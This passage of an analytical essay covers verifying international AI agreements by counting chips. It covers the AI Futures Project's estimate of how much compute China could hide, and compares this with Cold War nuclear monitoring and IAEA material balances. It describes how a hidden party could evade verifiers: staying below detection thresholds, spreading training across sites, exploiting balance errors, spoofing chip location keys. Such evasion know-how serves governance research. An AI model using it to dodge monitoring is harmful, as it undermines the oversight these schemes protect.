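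Readers soon supplied official figures that fit less well. One cited a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop here means 10¹⁵ operations a second). That would be 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or 0.8 million if 8-bit. Another, in the comments at ChinaTalk, cited an official claim that China processes 140 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day, and calculated that this would take 7.3 million H100e. Corvino's conversion rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour gives the same answer. Since 7.3 million is about thirty times his estimate for serving users, either the rate is far too low or the official count includes work that needs much less computing per token.

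The agreement does little to help find hidden runs. A secret project wouldn't appear among the workloads Corvino could list, and if it had obtained its chips secretly, they might not appear in Zakaria's count either. A proper balance subtracts the workloads from the supply, which leaves 2.2 million H100e. Corvino's 20% amounts to an assumption that these chips are idle, in transit or in reserve. Most of them probably are, but together they could carry out seven reference runs at once.

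### The AI Futures Project's estimate

Two governments working together could do much better than outsiders, because they could demand records from every chipmaker and data centre. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios covered in *First look* (2026) on 9 July, describes an agreement of this kind between the United States and China. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast.

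Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide. Investigators would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The chips would then move to licensed sites that both countries could audit, and factory inspectors would make sure new chips went there too.

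In a supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimated how much computing power China could divert if it began a year before the agreement, acted competently, and faced a competent American government. The 80% interval runs from 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The 98.5% figure is therefore near the pessimistic end of the interval.

This number is much smaller than the 10% error in the worked example, but it is a forecast of how well an agreement would work if the United States carried it out skilfully, not a measurement. It also leaves out any diversion that would give the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

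The interval is a share of the world's chips, but Astral Codex Ten treats it as a share of China's when it concludes that the United States could be confident of monitoring at least 98.5% of China's chips. If China had an eighth of the world's computing power and hid 1.5% of the world total, it would be hiding 12% of its own.

The larger the stock, the more 1.5% of it matters. At the end of 2025, 1.5% would have been 300,000 H100e, almost exactly one reference run. The plan's scenario has about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, so 1.5% would be 3 million, or ten reference runs. The supplement's median for what China could divert was about 1.5 million H100e when the plan appeared, before allowing for the chance that someone would discover the project later.

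In the branch of its scenario that follows a hidden project, the AI Futures Project assumed that the hidden project has about 500,000 H100e, enough to complete the reference run in 58 days. The team still expects the hidden project to progress slowly, because about half of the world's 200 million H100e would be doing AI research in the open, 200 times as many as the hidden project has. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team's modelling puts the time for a project with the missing 1.5% to reach an intelligence explosion at more than a decade.

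The team's members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, remain substantially uncertain, and think further work could greatly improve the analysis. They think others would very likely discover a project of 500,000 H100e even without new technology, but they are more confident of detection with the tools they expect by 2040, such as reliable lie detectors.

Critics of the plan have mostly attacked the assumptions around the 98.5% figure rather than the figure itself. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling the system "trustless" because each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its computing power, as well as the inspectors and their equipment. This affects the limit because the governments could locate 98.5% of the chips they know about and still miss any that appear in neither the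 declaration nor the sales records. Friedman also notes that the project concedes in its own assessment that many essential verification systems don't exist yet.

Another critic objected that the plan contains no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments, short of destroying each other's computing power. The AI Futures Project replied that even a loosely structured agreement would be significantly better than the status quo, and invited proposals for a better one. The critic then said that nuclear deterrence can rely on radar to show that missiles are in the air, whereas a warning of dangerous AI would be more like the verdict of a panel of experts known for disagreeing.

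A third objection is that a limit on chips may not limit capability, because researchers could discover a method that needs far fewer of them. The AI Futures Project answered that the plan would include significant efforts to slow such discoveries. The team reasons that new methods spread to hidden projects while chips do not, so the plan lets AI improve mainly by adding monitored chips. If those efforts fail and the same model comes to need only a tenth of the operations, 500,000 hidden H100e could do what 5 million do today, even though the limit on chips would still be correct.

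## When the hidden party can respond: lessons from nuclear monitoring

Neutrinos don't react to being counted, and LEP's errors, such as the beam-beam bias, were accidents unrelated to the number of neutrino types. By contrast, a developer or state hiding a training run can read what the verifier publishes, work out which part of the balance has the largest error, and keep its chips there. It can also lie about what it owns, refuse visits, or change its methods when it learns what the verifier is looking for.

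Nuclear monitors have decades of experience with opponents like this. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large industrial plant. Several governments have tried hard to conceal how much they make, and outsiders have used much the same subtraction against them, with mixed success.

### Soviet plutonium from krypton in the air

A reactor that makes plutonium also produces krypton-85, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 10.7 years. The gas stays inside the fuel until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel to extract the plutonium. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so it is difficult to capture, and plants usually release it through a chimney. The wind then carries it around the world.

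The Soviet Union never declared how much plutonium it had made for weapons. In *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals*, von Hippel, Albright and Levi (1986) estimated the amount from krypton-85 releases. They calculated the worldwide total, subtracted the releases from bomb tests and from non-communist countries, and attributed the remainder to the Soviet Union.

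Most accurate measurements came from within a few hundred kilometres of the French and British reprocessing plants, where the concentration can be more than twice the normal level. The team therefore relied mainly on air samples from ships sailing north to south through the Atlantic. It also had to add back the krypton that had already decayed. These are the results up to the end of 1983, in millions of curies, a unit of radioactivity:

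| Krypton-85 | Amount | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Total ever released | 144.8 | 4.8 |
| Known releases | about 86 | about 9 |
| Remainder | 59.2 | 10.2 |

As at LEP, the subtraction magnified the errors. The total was uncertain by 3% and the known releases by an assumed 10%, but the remainder was uncertain by 17%.

Even estimates of the known releases depended on what governments reported. France's figures for its plant at La Hague were about 50% higher than expected from its fuel records, and the French government didn't answer repeated requests for an explanation. The discrepancy was less than a million curies, but a million curies corresponds to more than two tonnes of plutonium.

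Each tonne of weapon-grade plutonium produces about 0.43 million curies of krypton-85, so the remainder corresponded to 140 ± 25 tonnes. Von Hippel and colleagues presented this as an upper bound, because some of the krypton must have come from the fuel of submarines, power stations and research reactors. When they applied the same method to the United States, they got 110 tonnes, whereas better data gave about 90.

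*The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (Diakov, 2011) gives the best later figure. It reconstructs the output of each reactor and reaches a total of 145 ± 8 tonnes for production up to 2010. The krypton bound is nearly the same, but it covers production only up to 1983. Diakov puts output at about 4.5 tonnes a year between 1966 and 1990, and at 15 tonnes in all after September 1994. Subtracting everything made after 1983 from Diakov's total leaves roughly 90 tonnes. The krypton bound was therefore correct, but as a best estimate it would have been more than 50% too high. The krypton estimate of yearly production from mid-1972 to 1983, 7.4 ± 2.8 tonnes, was also well above Diakov's 4.5.

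The method did worse in the early years. The remainder was −0.6 ± 1.0 million curies for mid-1955 and 0.0 ± 3.3 million for mid-1958, although Soviet reactors had been making plutonium since 1948 and the country had tested its first bomb in 1949. A remainder of zero was therefore compatible with a working nuclear arsenal, and the Soviet contribution didn't stand out clearly from the errors until about 1965.

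Even at its best, the method could not have found a small secret programme. Its final error was 25 tonnes of plutonium, enough for about 3,000 bombs at 8 kg each. The krypton-85 background has grown since then. *Update and improvement of the global krypton-85 emission inventory* estimates that the atmosphere held about 5,500 petabecquerels (149 million curies) at the end of 2009, roughly twice as much as at the start of 1984. Glaser, Walker and Schoeppner (2015), in *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85*, warn that this background may make a secret plant hard to detect, and that analysts need to know how the local concentration normally varies.

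In 2009, *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* still put the accuracy of outside estimates at no better than 30%. Diakov reduced the error in the Soviet estimate to about 6% by using historical documents and the memoirs of people who had worked on the programme. Better instruments contributed little to the improvement. According to Kovchegin (2020), in *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition*, Russia still reports nothing about its weapon-grade stock, so there is no official count to confirm Diakov's figure.

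The documents also show that Soviet production reactors could run far above their design power. Engineers designed the first for 100 MW and eventually ran it at 900 MW. They raised the next three from 300 to 1,200 MW each. An analyst who had counted the reactors correctly but assumed they ran at design power would have underestimated their output severalfold.

### Reading the Urals power grid from a photograph

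Enriching uranium in the 1950s took enormous amounts of electricity, so the CIA hoped to estimate Soviet production from the power supply in the Urals. The agency's economic analysts estimated how much electricity the region generated and how much ordinary users consumed, then looked for the nuclear plants' consumption in the difference. According to Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*, managers doubted that this would ever give reliable results.

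Charles Reeves, an engineer who had once controlled Boston's electricity supply, found another way. In August 1958 he showed Lowenhaupt a picture of the Urals grid's control room from the Soviet magazine Ogonyok. A diagram of the network covered the wall, and censors had taped over the names and meters.

Reeves recognised one panel as a hydroelectric station near Perm, because a Soviet trade journal had published the layout of its transmission lines. From there he worked outwards, matching other panels to stations whose number of generators he knew. Photographs from spy balloons showed where power lines cut through the forest. A book celebrating forty years of electricity in the Urals gave the length of a line to "Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles, but when Reeves measured that distance on a map, it reached the uranium enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk. He used more than a hundred references from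 Soviet newspapers and journals, as well as reports from returning prisoners of war.

In April 1959 he estimated that the enrichment plant received 1,000 MW, give or take 15%, and that the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym received 150 MW, give or take 30%. Photographs taken by a U-2 spy plane that July showed that his estimate for the enrichment plant was only about 10% too high. Clouds hid Kyshtym, so his estimate for the reactor went unchecked.

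Reeves did so well partly because he traced the lines and generating stations that supplied each site instead of relying on the regional subtraction. A 10% error in estimating one site's supply is far smaller than a 10% error in estimating the consumption of the Urals. For data centres, this favours examining substations and dedicated power plants over looking for a gap in national electricity statistics.

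But the CIA wanted to know how much uranium the plant enriched, and for that it needed the plant's efficiency. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, reports that by 1965 American analysts knew the power supply of the Soviet enrichment plants reasonably well but were still very uncertain about their efficiency and output. Photographs helped less than the agency had hoped. According to the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, interpreting one could take months because Soviet engineers had designed their own plants instead of copying American ones.

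Analysts also missed a change of technology. The plants they knew about enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. Centrifuges do this with a small fraction of the electricity. The Soviet Union started a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 and had a full industrial plant running by 1964. In an intelligence estimate that same year, American analysts judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the diffusion plants were so large.

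Soviet officials protected this misunderstanding. When Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet programme, patented a centrifuge in the West, they decided not to object because a protest would have revealed their interest. One of the designers later wrote that the secret had lasted more than thirty years.

The Soviet Union planned for observers from the beginning. In 1945 the physicist Igor Kurchatov argued for building the first plutonium plant beside a lake, because steam from cooling towers might reveal it. Even so, by 1965 US intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet centre that produced plutonium or enriched uranium. Bukharin concludes that Soviet secrecy hid what went on inside the buildings much better than it hid the buildings themselves, although some facilities without distinctive features seem to have escaped notice.

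### Material unaccounted for

The Urals analysts had no access to the plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has much more, because countries without nuclear weapons agree to declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. At regular intervals, the operator of a plant draws up a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Even if no nuclear material has been diverted, a plant's figure for material unaccounted for isn't zero, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error and a little material sticks to pipes and filters.

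The IAEA judges whether a discrepancy matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium, which a state could turn into a weapon within days or weeks, within about a month. Safeguards analysts typically aim for a 90% or 95% chance of detection, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

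A large reprocessing plant makes these goals very demanding. Suppose a plant handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing 8 tonnes of plutonium, and its yearly balance has a standard error of 1%:

- The standard error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.
- To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, inspectors can raise an alarm only when the discrepancy exceeds 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg.
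- To have a 95% chance of setting off that alarm, a loss has to be twice as large, about 263 kg. That is 33 significant quantities.

Detecting a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence would require a standard error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium. That is slightly smaller than the 0.037% uncertainty that theorists eventually reached for LEP's luminosity.

Monthly balances help because less plutonium passes through the plant between checks. With the same 1% error, inspectors could detect an abrupt loss of about 22 kg. But twelve tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Monthly balances also do little to detect someone who takes a small amount each month if the same measurement bias affects every balance.

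Someone who diverts nuclear material can either leave the shortfall in the accounts and rely on measurement error to hide it, or falsify the records so that the accounts balance. Inspectors therefore make some measurements of their own. They also use seals and cameras, which can reveal that someone has moved material even when the amount is too small to show up in the accounts.

None of this helps with material that a state never declared. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how IAEA safeguards largely missed Iraq's extensive clandestine programme, which came to light in 1991. North Korea's activities in the early 1990s exposed similar weaknesses in checking whether a declaration was complete. In response, states negotiated the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency broader inspection powers in countries that accept it.

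### The amount that matters can shrink

A 1% error in the chip balance matters more every year, because the chip stock grows while better training methods shrink the run that matters. A significant quantity of plutonium, by contrast, stays at 8 kg. The table uses the same rates as before, with the stock growing 2.6-fold a year and the operations needed for a fixed capability falling threefold a year.

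| | Total | Amount that matters | Share of total | What a 1% error could hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plant, one year | 8,000 kg | 8 kg | 0.1% | 10 significant quantities |
| AI chips, end of 2025 | 20 million H100e | 290,000 | 1.5% | 0.7 runs |
| AI chips, end of 2026 | 52 million H100e | 98,000 | 0.2% | 5 runs |
| AI chips, end of 2027 | 135 million H100e | 33,000 | 0.02% | 41 runs |

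At the end of 2025, the chip balance could tolerate a larger percentage error than the plutonium balance, because a reference run took up a larger share of the total. Two years later, it would need to be about four times as accurate as the plutonium balance, because the number of runs that could be hidden within a 1% error grows almost eightfold a year.

Whether the shrinking run matters depends on the purpose of the check. If an agreement aims to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, the hidden party needs fewer chips every year to exceed it. If the worry is that a rival will overtake the leading developers, the size of run that matters may grow as the leaders' runs do, and better algorithms that everyone knows about don't give the hidden party an advantage over them.

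Like the Soviet centrifuges, however, a secret improvement would make the verifier's estimates too low, even though the measurements behind them were correct.

To address this, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict research as well as training. It would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Enforcing a ban on ideas is much harder than counting chips. Whereas a centrifuge plant needed buildings and thousands of machines, a better training method may fit in a few pages of code, which inspectors cannot detect with a material balance.

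The hidden party can also adapt the size of its runs. LEP's count could not include neutrinos heavier than half the Z mass, but that limit had no effect on how heavy neutrinos are. A developer who knows the detection threshold can stay below it. Spreading training over many small sites would also weaken any search for large sites.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the residual

These difficulties are serious for a verifier who has only totals, but less so for one who can identify each chip. Nuclear inspectors distinguish between sites that handle material in bulk, such as plutonium in solution, and sites that hold it as separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. At the second kind of site, they can count the items and check their serial numbers, so measurement error hardly matters. Chips are also separate items, so with a registry of every chip and its location, a verifier could check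 a list instead of estimating a total.

Suppose a complete registry lists 20 million H100e in chips of equal size, and 290,000 of them are missing from their registered places. Inspectors who ask to see 205 randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of picking at least one that the owner can't produce. If owners also honestly misplace or fail to deregister 1% of their chips, and inspectors know that rate, they still need a sample of only about 830 chips to distinguish honest losses alone from honest losses plus the 290,000.

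Those figures rest on the strong assumptions that the registry includes every chip and that inspectors can be sure the chip they are looking at is the one on the list. The records also have to be more accurate when the relevant run is smaller. If only 33,000 of 135 million H100e are missing, a sample of about 12,000 would probably include a missing one, but honest mistakes would have to be much rarer than one in 4,000 for that to be evidence of a hidden run.

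*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, describes two main ways to keep such a registry accurate. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to check that none leave. This could start immediately if the host country let them in. Alternatively, chips could report their location by measuring how quickly they exchange messages with servers in known places. This would require less access, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret cryptographic key could make it appear to be somewhere else. It would also require new chips or an extra processor attached to each existing one.

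A country can refuse inspections. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation, and that nuclear inspectors already treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of one. The hidden party's response to a request is itself evidence, an advantage the LEP physicists didn't have.

Even if the hidden party adapts, a verifier may need only one detection method to succeed. If six independent methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a hidden project, the project would escape all six about 12% of the time. With three such methods, it would escape about 34% of the time.

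Baker and colleagues propose six layers of this kind, which they describe as "largely independent":

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence activities, including spies, hacking and intercepted communications

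Baker and colleagues leave satellite images and open-source information off the list, calling them "less robust" and treating them as supplements. Each layer must be able, when fully developed, to verify compliance by itself. That includes ruling out hidden data centres and checking how known ones use their chips, which satellite images can't show.

The Cold War record partly supports this ranking. American aerial and satellite photographs found the Soviet production centres but didn't reveal the centrifuges inside one of them. But Bukharin judges that long-range technical systems, including overhead photography, were the best sources the United States had. The Soviet Union allowed no inspectors, and its security services made recruiting spies very hard. Nuclear plants were rare and often distinctive, whereas a secret data centre could look like any of the thousands of legal ones. Satellite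 images are therefore likely to matter most where a verifier has no access, and to be less reliable for data centres than they were for nuclear plants.

Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and Baker and colleagues list it among the methods closest to ready. But its success depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. If 500 people knew, and each had an independent 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%. With 50 people, it is about 10%. These chances are rarely independent, though, because a government that can frighten one employee into silence can usually frighten the others.

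The Soviet programme shows how far a state may go to prevent leaks. It housed its nuclear workers in ten closed cities, censored their letters, and for years let them leave only with permission. It sent prisoners who had built the plants to remote camps to finish their sentences. The authorities kept German scientists on the project away from direct weapons work and made them wait two years before leaving. Those who returned home still gave the West much of its first information about Soviet facilities and their technical direction.

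Detecting a project once does not always stop it either, because someone has to recognise the evidence, believe it and act on it in time. The US had been investigating Megaspeed for about two years before the blacklisting, while the reference run takes 100 days. The IAEA bases its deadline for plutonium on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon, and a comparable deadline for AI would have to be well under 100 days. A yearly chip balance could reveal a hidden cluster only after its owner had finished training and copied the model elsewhere.

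Not every violator depends on secrecy. Allison and Herzog use political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between states that hide a weapons programme, states that "hedge" by building legal capabilities they could later use for weapons, and states that "sprint" openly for a bomb. A country with a large declared fleet of chips serving customers could hedge without breaking any rule. If it then decided to sprint, it could switch the fleet to training while every chip stayed at its registered location. Detecting the switch would require monitoring how the chips are used, and preventing it would require some physical restriction.

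Scher and Thiergart find one such restriction especially promising. They suggest limiting how much data can flow into and out of a small group of chips, so that the group can still answer users' questions but can't efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips, but not to the owner's code. This approach is appealing because the verifier wouldn't have to infer from power readings or chip-hours what the chips had been doing.

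Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifying many kinds of AI agreement is probably feasible, even if governments need to do it very soon, but that it would take substantial political will and some participation from the inspected countries. Most of the methods they examined still need years of development, though they think inspectors with enough physical access could often do without the missing technology. The main difficulties they name include better algorithms, training spread across many sites, and identifying what chips are doing when their owner wants to mislead inspectors.

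Detection methods may also improve too slowly. Allison and Herzog observe that nuclear monitoring has advanced mostly in bursts after crises, such as the discovery in Iraq, while technologies that help build weapons improve more continuously. Their model starts with detection ahead by 50 points to 20, but these numbers are illustrative. If chip monitoring improved only after a crisis, there would also be more untracked chips to trace by then.
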